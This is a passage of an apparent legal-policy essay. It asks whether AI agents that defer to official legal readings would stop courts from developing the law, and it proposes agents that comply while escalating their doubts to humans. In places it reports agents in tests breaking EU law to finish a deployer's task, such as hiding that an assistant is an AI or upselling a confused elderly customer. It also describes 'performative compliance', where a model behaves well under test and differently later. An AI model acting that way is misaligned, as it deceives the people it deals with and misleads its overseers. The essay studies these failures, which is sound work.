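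The government's own legal interpretations could gain weight in the same way. Government AI agents might apply an Office of Legal Counsel opinion uniformly for thirty years. If a case then arose, the government's lawyers could cite that history as long-standing practice. Roberts also quoted James Madison's view that new laws stay obscure until "a series of particular discussions and adjudications" settles their meaning. If every agent obeyed the official reading, a law's meaning could look settled without any discussion or adjudication.

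### Ten years without an unlicensed thermostat

If every thermostat firm's AI agent had followed the bulletin for ten years before an owner took the question to court, the agency's lawyer could argue that the whole trade understands "electrical installation" to include thermostat wiring. She could say that the rule can't be much of a burden because nobody has complained, although Hadfield pointed out that courts rarely hear from people who comply. She could add that the legislature has had ten years to correct the bulletin and has not, an argument that American courts sometimes accept but often distrust.

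How strongly the silence supports the bulletin depends on who was silent. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the bulletin has a 50% chance of being right. If people had been running the firms, she might put the chance of ten years without a challenge at 60% if the bulletin was right but only 10% if it was wrong, because somebody would probably have challenged a mistaken one. The silence would then be six times as likely if the bulletin was right, so she should raise her estimate that it is right to about 86%.

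If deferring AI agents ran every firm, ten quiet years were certain whether or not the bulletin was correct, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If one firm in ten still made its own decisions, and the firms acted independently, ten quiet years would be only about 1.2 times as likely if the bulletin was correct as if it was wrong, and her estimate should rise to about 54%. A judge who didn't know about the software, or didn't think about it, would be far too confident in the bulletin.

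Reliance is harder to dismiss. Over ten years, licensed electricians may have hired apprentices for thermostat work, and insurers may have priced their policies assuming that only electricians did it. Both would lose money if the judge rejected the bulletin, whether people or software had obeyed it. Courts consider reliance when deciding whether to overrule a precedent, and a judge might reasonably hesitate here for the same reason.

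The delay also discourages the challenge. Suppose winning is worth $10,000 to the owner and the case costs him $5,000. The case is worth bringing at Gibson's first-year odds of 80%, when he can expect to gain $8,000 from the ruling, but not at the later odds of 20%, when he can expect only $2,000. The same drop in odds would affect an AI agent that predicts court rulings instead of deferring to the agency. It might have accepted thermostat jobs in the first year, but it would probably refuse them if installed in the tenth.

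### Courts can discount programmed obedience

Courts do not have to accept common practice as the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals court for New York considered two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a storm. Without reliable radios, the tugs had missed weather warnings. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what nearly everyone did. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

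Hand was dealing with an industry that took too little care, which leads to wrecks and lawsuits. If every tug carried a radio it didn't need, nobody would be hurt and no court would hear about it. Hand could also point to the one company that had supplied radios, but a judge facing ten years of uniform compliance would have no such exception.

When courts override a custom, they may also require more caution than before. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held an eye doctor liable for not giving a younger patient a simple glaucoma test. Expert witnesses had testified that the profession did not require the test for people under forty, of whom only one in 25,000 had the disease. Gibson thinks the ruling encouraged wasteful testing. A later study suggested that the witnesses were wrong about the custom and that many eye doctors were already testing younger patients.

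Copyright offers better examples of courts refusing to let common practice change the law. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), an appeals court held that copyright owners cannot prevent others from relying on fair use merely by selling licences for uses that transform the original. Gibson counts this among the rulings that made him wonder whether he had been too pessimistic. He proposes that courts ask why people bought licences and give little weight to markets that grew out of fear of being sued.

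A judge could ask the same question about AI agents, and might get a clearer answer. It is hard to prove why a film-maker paid for a clip ten years ago, but a developer's documents could show that its agents were built to follow every agency bulletin, right or wrong. Their compliance would then not be evidence that this bulletin was right. But the owner would have to obtain those documents and persuade a judge or jury to ignore what looks like agreement across an entire trade.

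The agents' records could help him. Some patent users pay for a licence while stating in the contract that they don't believe they need one, and an agent that recorded its doubts as it complied would leave similar evidence. Without such records, a judge who disregarded the ten years of silence would be back at 50% and would have no recent unlicensed installations to show whether the work was dangerous.

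## What would keep the law developing anyway?

The installer who defies a bulletin is only one source of court cases. People also sue over accidents, broken contracts and lost jobs, often when neither side has ignored an official reading. If most new precedent comes from disputes like these, courts could keep developing the law even if every AI agent deferred to official readings. Legislatures and agencies can also change the law without a lawsuit.

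### Disputes that arise even when everyone defers

AI agents can defer to an official reading only if one exists, and new technology keeps raising legal questions, often years before officials answer them. Before the licensing agency published its bulletin, thermostat firms had to decide for themselves what "electrical installation" meant, and AI agents would have had to do the same. Some would presumably have taken the work, and a licensed competitor or an unhappy homeowner could then have sued. The court would have interpreted the statute without any bulletin to consider.

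Contracts should keep producing disputes, because no official has ever interpreted most of them. Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that sign contracts, license patents and sometimes need the courts. In one of his examples, an agent buys market data for a start-up and the seller fails to deliver it. Both sides could follow every official reading and still disagree about what the seller had promised. The start-up would have to sue, since the agent has no standing. But if agents make far more contracts than people do now, courts may see more contract disputes.

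Officials also contradict one another. The United States has 13 federal appeals courts, which sometimes read the same statute differently. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* covers the disagreements that arose in 2025. These conflicts give the Supreme Court a reason to take up the question, as Alito expected in *Davis*. But new conflicts would be less likely if AI systems always deferred to official readings.

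In many other disputes, both sides accept the rule and disagree about the facts. A homeowner says the installer crossed two wires, and the installer says the furnace was already failing. Most such trials don't change the law, but some force a court to decide what a vague standard requires. The tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* hadn't defied any official reading of the law, and the judges still had to decide whether reasonable care included a radio. AI systems that deferred to official readings would have accidents too, so courts would keep getting negligence cases.

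### How many appeals depend on defiance?

Court statistics allow a rough estimate of how many cases deference would remove. The table uses federal figures for the year to September 2025 from U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2025). For agencies' decisions, it uses a regional breakdown that U.S. Courts (2025) also published.

| Type of appeal | Number filed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 9,392 | 22% |
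| Prisoners' petitions | 8,430 | 20% |
| Agencies' decisions | 5,611 | 13% |
| Other, mostly civil | 18,391 | 44% |
| Total | 41,824 | |

Every criminal appeal begins with an alleged violation, but AI agents could have prevented few of them. In U.S. Courts (2025) figures on new prosecutions, nearly four in five federal defendants faced immigration, drug or firearms charges, which often involve physical acts that software does not perform, such as crossing a border or carrying a gun. Fraud and regulatory offences, which an agent could more easily commit or refuse to commit, accounted for about 9% of defendants. If criminal appeals have the same mix, about 800 of them concern conduct that an agent might have refused.

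Civil cases are harder to sort because nearly all of them accuse someone of breaking the law, even though the accused may have had no official reading to follow or may have followed one exactly. According to TRAC's *Civil Filings for August 2025* (2025), personal injury and contract claims made up about a third of new federal civil cases that month, and most of those probably did not begin with anyone defying an official reading. Civil rights claims made up another 17.4%. Many of these accuse officials of going too far, and they would continue wherever the official reading allowed the officials' conduct.

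If 10% to 30% of the 24,000 civil and agency appeals arose because someone acted against an official reading, universal deference would remove those appeals and the 800 criminal ones, or between 8% and 19% of all federal appeals. The 10% to 30% is a guess, and the estimate leaves out prisoners' petitions, most of which concern past convictions or conditions in prison. But the true share of appeals removed would have to be several times higher before federal appeals courts ran short of cases.

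Only a small share of cases resemble the thermostat dispute. Federal trial courts received 784 lawsuits over forfeitures and penalties in 2025, compared with 28,613 over contracts. Agencies also impose fines without going to a trial court first, and some of the 5,611 appeals against agency decisions concern those fines. But more than half of all 5,611 appeals were in the Ninth Circuit, where most probably involve deportation.

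The number of filings is a poor measure of how much precedent courts create, though. Many appeals end without a binding opinion, and a routine contract case may add nothing to the law, while *Griswold* would have counted as one appeal among tens of thousands. *The Supreme Court — The Statistics* (2025) counts only 58 cases with full opinions in the Court's 2024 term. If a few of those cases depended on someone defying an official reading of the law, deference could prevent important rulings while hardly changing the caseload.

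Having many cases in one field also doesn't develop the law in another. For example, an installer can't learn from a thousand contract rulings whether he needs a licence to move a 24-volt wire.

### How often legislatures step in

A legislature could settle the thermostat dispute by adding one sentence to the licensing statute. Congress has often amended federal statutes this way after the Supreme Court interpreted them. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. They counted a statute as an override if it rejected the Court's holding, would have changed the result of the case, or changed how later cases would be decided.

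Half of the overrides came within about 4.6 years of the decision. When Congress mainly wanted to correct what it saw as a misreading, half came within 2.5 years. Both figures are well below the ten years that a bad reading lasts on average in the two-rule example, but they leave out mistaken decisions that Congress never overrode.

The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act shows how an override can happen. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that Ledbetter had waited too long to sue her employer, Goodyear, over unequal pay. In dissent, Justice Ginsburg invited Congress to correct the majority's reading, and Congress did so in 2009. Christiansen and Eskridge found that overrides were more common after close votes, after judges invited Congress to act, and after the Court rejected a federal agency's reading. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides*, which uses data from 1946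 to 1990, finds that Congress overrode decisions it disagreed with ideologically.

Most overrides were routine updates to bankruptcy, tax, copyright and similar laws, and had little to do with rebuking the Court. They often had support from both parties, and some replaced decisions that were decades old. This is good evidence against the worry that deferential AI would stop the law developing, because a legislature can modernise a statute without a recent violation to prompt it or a judge admitting a mistake.

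But some of the signals that prompt overrides come from litigation. If no court hears the thermostat case, legislators won't see a close vote or a judge's dissent asking them to act. The studies also count only corrections of Supreme Court decisions, so they don't show how often legislatures fix an agency's reading that no court has examined.

Agencies strongly influence which readings Congress corrects. The Justice Department or another federal agency was noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides in Christiansen and Eskridge's study, and Congress adopted the agency's view in three-quarters of those. An agency that loses in court therefore has a good chance of help from Congress. The thermostat firms, however, need a legislature to side with them against an agency. Businesses have often won overrides, so the firms might succeed if they organised. The poor and prisoners rarely won them,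 although women and racial minorities fared better in Congress than in the Supreme Court.

#### Overrides have become rare

Congress passed 104 overrides in the 1990s but only 28 in the 2000s, and the median wait for one grew to almost eight years. The law professor Richard Hasen found a similar fall using a narrower method. His count, which the Constitutional Accountability Center reproduces, fell from 12 per two-year Congress between 1975 and 1990 to 2.8 between 2001 and 2012.

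Hasen blames the decline in overrides on growing polarisation between the parties. Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo (2015), in *The Conscious Congress*, reply that overrides peaked in the 1990s, when the parties were already moving apart. They put more weight on a change in Congress's agenda. After 2001 it spent more time on terrorism, trade, taxes and health insurance, where court decisions matter less, and less time revising the older statutes that courts interpret every day. If they are right, overrides could recover when Congress returns to those statutes.

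Congressional overrides had not recovered by the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that both parties resented rulings from the latest term, but analysts still expected no legislation in response. It names the Ledbetter Act of 2009 as the last direct reply to the Court, though Christiansen and Eskridge also count an override in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. Even agreement between the parties may not be enough. In 2010 the Court began narrowing what inventors can patent, and lawmakers from both parties have introduced bills to change those rules for nearly a decade, but all have stalled.

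Courts still rely on Congress to correct them. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Supreme Court gave extra weight to its past readings of statutes because critics "can take their objections across the street" to Congress. Judges who expect Congress to fix a mistake are less likely to fix it themselves. Constitutional rulings are even harder to undo. After the Court ruled in 2026 against President Trump's limits on birthright citizenship, the Speaker of the House said changing the result would probably require a constitutional amendment.

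### Agencies can change their minds

An agency can quickly withdraw its own bulletin. Christiansen and Eskridge predicted that agencies would do more of the work of updating the law as Congress did less, partly by adopting new readings that worked around old court decisions. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to depart from an earlier judicial reading if the statute was ambiguous. That permission rested on *Chevron*, which the Court overruled in 2024, so agencies probably have less room to do this now.

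Officials can still correct readings that no court has reviewed, provided they have a reason to look at them again. That reason could be a lost case, complaints, or a change of government, which often brings in officials who want different rules. Of these, only a lost case depends on someone breaking the law.

When legislators or agencies do correct a reading, obedient AI agents could make the correction take effect sooner. American courts are slow to notice new statutes. *Communication Breakdown* (2020) compares citations to Supreme Court decisions that the Court later overruled, decisions that Congress overrode, and similar decisions that nobody had repudiated. Citations soon fell after the Court overruled a decision, but after Congress overrode one, they declined no faster than citations to decisions that were still good law. Most overridden decisions were still widely cited as controlling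 ten years later.

Legal research services are partly to blame when courts follow precedents that Congress has overridden. The services rely mainly on later court opinions to decide whether a precedent is out of date, and on average they take more than four years to flag one that Congress has overridden. Citation counts can't prove that any particular judge made a mistake, since part of an overridden decision may still be good law. But the study also examined cases decided after Congress broadened the legal definition of disability in 2008, and found courts still applying the narrower definition that Congress had rejected.

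An AI agent that checked the current text of every statute each morning would not make this mistake. If the legislature exempted low-voltage work on Monday, every thermostat firm could take bookings on Tuesday. An agent that deferred to the latest court opinion might copy the court's error for every firm that used it.

### Courts that can act without a violation

Some legal systems let courts examine a law before anyone has broken it. In Germany, the federal government, any state government or a quarter of the members of parliament (the Bundestag) can ask the Federal Constitutional Court whether a statute is constitutional. Lawyers call this abstract review because it doesn't require a dispute between particular people. In 1974, opposition members and five state governments challenged a new law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. The court suspended that part of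 the law before it took effect and struck it down the following year.

A German statute could therefore come before judges even if every person and machine obeyed it. But somebody with political power has to want the case, and in a typical year there are only a few applications, usually about laws that divide the parties. A quarter of a parliament is unlikely to apply over a law on installing thermostats. The procedure also tests statutes against the constitution, so it wouldn't help an installer who thinks that an agency has misread an ordinary licensing law.

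Many of the Court of Justice of the European Union's cases come from national courts, which can ask it what a piece of EU law means if they need the answer to decide a case. A court whose decisions can't be appealed generally has to ask. There must be a real dispute, but neither side needs to have disobeyed anyone. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch importer paid a customs duty it believed broke the European treaties, then claimed the money back. The Dutch tribunal referred the question to the European court, which ruled that people can rely on treaty rights in their own national courts.

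An AI agent handling the importer's paperwork could have paid the duty without objecting, and the case would still have gone ahead. Paying first and suing later works well for taxes and fees, because a court can order a refund. It works less well when the official reading prevents a transaction. The thermostat firm has no payment to claim back, and it may not know which customers it would have had.

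### How close are AI agents to universal deference?

Today's AI agents are far from obeying every official reading of the law. In its LARA tests, which began in May 2026 with ten scenarios, Aithos tempts agents in a simulated business to break EU law. In one scenario, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. In another, a customer service agent can sell an expensive package to an elderly customer who has misunderstood a routine message. By the follow-up study, Aithos had tested 18 models, which refused the illegal act between 14% and 56% of the time.

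Aithos then repeated the tests with much clearer instructions. It told the agent which jurisdiction it was in and that it must follow EU law and its provider's usage policy. It also gave the agent the relevant statutory text and worked examples of violations, including the patterns used in the scenarios. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) got above 39%.

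Commenters on *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* objected that its title is misleading, because the same deployer who told the agents to follow the law also gave them a task that required breaking it. One commenter replied that such a conflict is realistic, since a company's legal department might write the general instructions and its marketing department the task. Whether or not the title is fair, many of the agents put the deployer's task ahead of official readings of the law. Kolt and colleagues describe the same priority in training, where developers mainly teach AI systems to follow users' instructions and company policies.

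Judges rarely learn much when an agent breaks the law without a competing interpretation of it. But the AI Act is new, so a prosecution over the dental appointment could produce an early ruling on when software must identify itself.

Compliance could improve quickly. Aithos checked how often models broke their developers' usage policies. Grok 4.3 did so in 79% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 2%. The exact figures are doubtful because the policies are vague and AI judges scored the runs without a lawyer correcting them. Still, Claude's low rate suggests that developers can get a model to follow a written rule almost all the time if they want to.

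The difference greatly affects how many cases arise. Suppose that agents now make the decision for all 300 firms that would have ignored the thermostat bulletin. If the agents obeyed 44% of the time, 168 firms would carry on, and at the invented rates used earlier there would be roughly one appeal for every two bulletins. At 98%, six firms would carry on, and there would be roughly one appeal for every fifty. Neither percentage is a forecast for thermostat firms, and the calculation shows only that the worry depends much more on the last few percentage points of compliance than on the first forty.

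There is less evidence about how much work agents do than about how well they obey. Kolt points to Claude Code, a tool that carries out software engineering tasks by itself, and to start-ups whose founders use agents for market research, prototypes and investor pitches. These examples show what agents can take over, but not what share of any regulated activity they already do. Coding and market research also raise fewer licensing questions than wiring a house does.

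### Where the worry remains

Deference hinders the law's development most where officials have given one clear reading that is wrong, out of date or untested, and AI agents handle nearly all the conduct that reading covers. If the reading is unclear, agents may interpret it differently and their disputes may end up in court. If people still do much of the work themselves, some will ignore the reading.

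The fields most exposed are therefore likely to be those that consist almost entirely of paperwork. Pensions are a plausible example, because an agent could do most of what a pension fund does, including the calculations, letters and official filings. Christiansen and Eskridge also found surprisingly few overrides in pensions, as they did in telecommunications, energy and housing. That may mean that the Supreme Court has read pension law well, or that Congress seldom gets round to revising it.

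Suppose a regulator publishes a formula for early retirement benefits that misreads the statute, and every pension fund's AI agent adopts it the same day. Appeals over funds using their own formulas would disappear, even if the total number of appeals nationwide hardly changed. A retiree underpaid by $12 a month would have a good legal claim, but she would first have to discover that the formula was wrong, and checking her fund's arithmetic wouldn't reveal that. Today she might find out from a former colleague whose fund interprets the statute differently and pays him more.

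## How could an AI obey and still pass on its doubts?

A pension fund's AI agent that applied the regulator's mistaken formula might also have noticed that it didn't match the statute. If the agent only defers, it tells nobody about the mismatch. But it could apply the formula and also tell the fund's trustees that the formula looks wrong. This is called escalation. The AI system follows the official reading and reports its doubt about the law to a human.

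### From a doubt to a report

In the thermostat trade, escalation would start when a firm's agent finds the licensing bulletin. Before changing any bookings, the agent would work out its own reading of "electrical installation" from the statute and earlier cases. It might conclude that the phrase covers only the mains wiring. An agent that loaded the bulletin as a rule would have no reading of its own to compare with it, and so no doubts to report.

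The agent then estimates the chance that a court would reject the bulletin after full argument, say 40%. A lawyer can't do much with a number alone, so the agent should add its reasons, such as an older statute that uses the phrase narrowly, and the best reply to them, such as the danger to furnaces. Then it complies, and the firm stops offering thermostat work just as soon as it would have if the agent had no doubts.

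Next, the agent tells the owner that the firm has stopped fitting thermostats, that this will cost about $4,000 a year, and that there is a respectable argument against the bulletin. Even if the agent's legal opinion is poor, the owner still learns about the lost work.

Finally, the agent records the statute, the bulletin, the rival reading and the jobs it turned away. One owner is unlikely to sue over $4,000. But if 3,000 firms send such records to their trade association, the association can see that one phrase is costing its members $12 million a year and look for a firm with standing and good facts. The records don't guarantee that any firm would sue or get a hearing.

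### What to report, and to whom

Designers have to decide how much doubt an AI should have before it reports that doubt. They can't borrow a threshold from judges, who haven't agreed on one. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) cites Justice Brett Kavanaugh's observation that judges differ on how clear a statute must be before they call it unambiguous.

The threshold for reporting a doubt could depend on what is at stake. If reading a report takes $200 worth of the owner's time and the bulletin costs him $4,000 a year, the report is worth sending when the bulletin has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, assuming that a report leads to a correction. For the whole trade, even a 0.1% chance of recovering $12 million is worth $12,000, enough to pay a lawyer for a first look. Agents could therefore record faint doubts for the association and send owners only the stronger ones.

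Deciding who should hear the AI's doubts is harder. According to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. An agent with such duties would report to its owner first and probably need permission to tell anyone else. But some owners would keep quiet. For example, a large firm that already employs licensed electricians gains from a strict bulletin, because the bulletin drives out smaller competitors.

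Agents could also report their doubts to the agency, which can correct its bulletin without a lawsuit. The agency might instead ignore the reports or use them to prepare its defence. A public register would be harder to ignore, but owners might turn off a feature that published their legal doubts.

Confidentiality matters partly because a report could hurt the firm later. If the owner went back to fitting thermostats, the report would show that he knew about the bulletin, and a court might treat the breach as deliberate. The association can count the affected firms without his name or his customers' addresses. Until a firm volunteers to sue, it needs only the disputed words, the rival reading, the state and a rough figure for lost work.

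The agent could also help prepare the lawsuit. A human lawyer would have to check its work, because courts increasingly receive filings that cite cases made up by AI, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. If one company's model drafted most challenges to official readings, that company could influence which doubts the courts heard. A cautious design would let the agent supply the facts and the arguments on both sides but leave the decision to sue to people. The agent could present the arguments in an argument graph, a format described in the workshop proceedings that shows each legal argument and how it supports the conclusion, so that a reader can check every step.

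### Paying a disputed tax and suing for it back

American tax law already lets people comply with a reading they dispute and then challenge it in court. In *Flora v. United States* (1960), a taxpayer had deducted losses on commodity trading from his ordinary income. The government said they were capital losses, which saved him less tax, and assessed him for $28,908.60. He paid $5,058.54 and sued to get it back. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he had to pay the whole assessment before a federal trial court could hear his refund suit.

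Under this rule the government gets its money on time, and because the taxpayer has already paid, a court can't dismiss the dispute as hypothetical. Before suing, he must ask the tax authority for a refund and state his grounds, and he generally can't raise new ones in court. An AI agent that paid a client's tax and recorded its doubts would therefore have prepared much of the refund claim.

Some people can't afford to pay first, but taxpayers can usually take an income tax dispute to a separate Tax Court without paying if they file within 90 days of the government's notice. For some other taxes, such as those on wages, an employer can pay the tax on one worker and sue over that amount. Legislatures and courts can therefore make it affordable to challenge a reading while obeying it. The thermostat firm has no such procedure and has made no payment that it could sue to recover.

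### Obey now, grieve later

Similarly, a worker in a unionised workplace in the United States who thinks an order breaks the union contract should normally carry it out and file a grievance afterwards. Harry Shulman, who arbitrated disputes between Ford and the United Auto Workers, gave the classic explanation of this rule in 1944. Production can't stop while the two sides argue, and an arbitrator can award the worker back pay if she was right.

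The rule has exceptions. Workers needn't obey an order to commit a crime or do something unusually dangerous, and arbitrators sometimes excuse a refusal when no later award could repair the harm. Federal law also protects some refusals. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance men had refused to work on a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell to his death there. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help another way.

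The exceptions would suit AI agents well. If a bulletin told installers to bypass a furnace's safety switch, an agent should refuse, even if it was sure the agency had the authority to give that instruction. An agent should also refuse when compliance would do irreparable harm to someone, but it needs a narrow definition of that harm. Otherwise, it could count every lost sale as irreparable harm and disobey.

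The rest of the analogy is weaker. A worker who obeys has a union to take up her grievance and a neutral arbitrator to decide it, and she can recover what she lost. The owner of a thermostat firm may not belong to an association, and agencies seldom pay damages for misreading a statute. If he wins after three years, he can start fitting thermostats again, but he probably won't get back the $12,000 he lost. An escalation system without some equivalent of back pay would leave people to bear the cost of officials' mistakes.

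### Can models recognise doubtful law?

Escalation depends on agents noticing that a law is doubtful, and the few direct tests are discouraging. Scher took eight Ninth Circuit cases and checked whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, agreed with the court about whether the legal text was ambiguous. It disagreed in four of them, the result expected from random guessing. With only eight cases, though, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

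A newer test suggests that models miss minority readings in particular. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. The examiners and models agreed where the grading rules were clear. But the rules did not say whether leaving out the decisive legal citation should determine an answer's grade band or only its place within the band. Two examiners read the rules one way and the third another, and both readings were coherent. On the contested items, 22 of the 26 models gave grades in or near the majority's range, and only one, a small model, came close to the minority's.

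The study also warns that selecting a model for its agreement with a panel of people guarantees the majority's reading. Similarly, a developer who selected agents for their agreement with officials could end up with agents that rarely identified a rival reading.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call the general problem "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when a model assigns one meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having staff review each book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't think collapse is inevitable, and they propose designing systems that show users where a term is open to dispute.

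#### Unstable answers

Models also give inconsistent answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real cases and asked which side should win. The models sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question again, even on the setting meant to make their output as repeatable as possible.

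Rewording a question causes more trouble. In a 2025 paper, the law professor Jonathan Choi asked several models five legal questions, each paraphrased 2,000 ways, and found that the wording considerably affected the answers. The same year, Brandon Waldon and co-authors showed how easily someone could change a model's judgment by subtly editing the question. In a broader test, reported in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment every time.

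That result understates how consistent the strongest model, GPT-4, was. It gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that the customer is not covered, would confuse people too. But even with the four most troublesome wordings removed, the models were consistent in only a third of cases.

A model could answer consistently and still be wrong about what people think. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint into her walls, and her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people asked the same question thought she was covered. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating a model's probability for the word "yes" as its confidence in a legal conclusion, so an agent that passes on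 its doubts would need a better way to measure them.

#### Models that follow precedent closely

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 federal judges. The model decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of both GPT-4o and law students, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges had responded to sympathy. Telling the model to act more like a human judge made no difference.

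In his 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner attributes this formalism to training on the "official story", the reasons that judges publish. A model like this should be good at finding and obeying the official reading. It may be less good at noticing that a precedent has started to produce unfair results, which often prompts a court to reconsider it.

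Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced. The workshop proceedings report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Law exams usually reward arguments on both sides, so newer models can probably recognise doubt when asked to, but a booking agent would have to notice it without being asked.

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Reporting a doubt is a less demanding task, because the firm complies either way and a person checks the report before anyone sues.

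### What poor judgment would do to the reports

Suppose a firm's agent applies 1,000 official readings a year, and competent lawyers would call 50 of them doubtful. If the agent flagged half the readings at random, it would send 500 reports, and only 25 would deserve attention. The owner would soon stop opening them. If the agent instead caught 80% of the doubtful readings and wrongly flagged 10% of the clear ones, it would send 135 reports, and 40 would be useful. A trade association with a lawyer could tolerate that many reports, but they would still be too many for a two-person firm.

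Failing to flag a real problem could do more damage than raising a false alarm. If no agent in the state questioned the thermostat bulletin, the agency could tell a judge that thousands of systems had compared it with the statute and found nothing wrong. The agency couldn't make that argument if the agents had no escalation feature.

Pooling the reports wouldn't remove errors that the agents share. If any two agents' judgments have a correlation of ρ, then n reports carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 3,000 agents and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1 independent reports. The association would learn a good deal about how much work its members had lost, but hardly more about the law than it could learn from one agent.

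Random instability would mislead the association differently. If the same model called the bulletin wrong 60% of the time, about 1,800 firms would report a doubt and 1,200 would not. That would look like a real division of legal opinion, although it came from one model's inconsistent answers. A firm could also keep rewording the question until it got the answer it wanted, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

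Some of this is fixable. An agent could answer several wordings of the question and report how often its answer changed, separately from its estimate of the legal doubt. The association could run the question through models from different companies. It could also have lawyers examine a random sample of unflagged readings to estimate how many doubts the agents had missed.

It is harder to check whether a report gives the agent's actual reasons. Posner said in his lecture that the reasons a model offers may not be what produced its decision. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while being tested and behaves differently later. The paper cites research suggesting that models can leave steps out of their written reasoning. Someone would therefore need to check a log of doubts against what the agent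 did, such as which jobs it accepted.

### Agents that predict the courts

In the fourth question on their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an agent should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. One of their options is to act on a prediction of how a court would rule, which can still lead to court cases. The table compares an agent that does this with deferring agents in the thermostat trade. It assumes that the escalating agent reports any doubt above 20% and that the predicting agent reports nothing.

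| Estimated chance that a court would reject the bulletin | Deferring agent, no reports | Deferring agent that escalates | Predicting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Refuses jobs | Refuses jobs | Refuses jobs |
| 40% | Refuses jobs | Refuses jobs and reports its doubt | Refuses jobs |
| 70% | Refuses jobs | Refuses jobs and reports its doubt | Takes jobs, so the agency may fine the firm |

If a bulletin has a 70% chance of failing in court, only the predicting agent produces a dispute for a court to decide. If the chance is 40%, that agent obeys and nobody hears about its doubt. If 100 bulletins each had a 30% chance of failing, the agent would follow all of them, even though about 30 would be wrong. It would also need to escalate its doubts, or those mistakes would stay hidden.

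Federal courts make similar predictions when they have to apply state law and the state's decisions don't settle the point. They make an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar both these courts and AI agents from factoring bribery into their predictions, but it isn't obvious what else the predictions should leave out. If real judges respond to a sympathetic defendant, as they did in the experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, an accurate prediction would have to take sympathy into account. An agent might then decide that the same job was legal for a struggling family firm and illegal for a chain.

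O'Keefe and colleagues also want a way to tell whether an agent is following a reasonable reading in good faith or just rationalising. A predicting agent is more tempted to rationalise, because a favourable forecast lets the firm keep its customers. An escalating agent declines the job whatever it concludes, so its opinion has less effect on the firm's income. Escalation also avoids the risk of thousands of firms using the same model all defying the agency on the same day.

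### Presidential readings and powerful judges

O'Keefe and colleagues ask, in their eighth question, whether requiring the government's AI agents to refuse illegal orders would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. An agent might decline to act because it concluded that the president had misread the law.

Escalation would avoid most of this conflict, since the agent would follow the president's reading and report its doubts. But if it reported only to the Office of Legal Counsel, which may have written the reading, those doubts might never reach anyone else. Congress or an inspector general could review its reports more independently, though the White House would probably object that its legal advice is confidential.

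Complying first is also a bad default in the cases that worried O'Keefe and colleagues most. If government lawyers approved a round of unlawful arrests, people would be jailed before anyone had read the agent's report. Under an exception for irreparable harm, like the one in labour arbitration, the agent would have to refuse. That would raise the constitutional question again, but for far fewer orders.

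The ninth question is how to keep law-following AI from concentrating power, for example in a single district judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a randomly chosen panel. This has a precedent, since Congress already sends certain election cases to three judges because those cases need unusual public acceptance. If one judge in ten held an eccentric view of a statute, a single randomly chosen judge would impose it 10% of the time, while a majority of three would do so 2.8% of the time. Random selection would help even more where people can choose where to sue, because someone who wanted the eccentric ruling could otherwise pick a judge who would give it.

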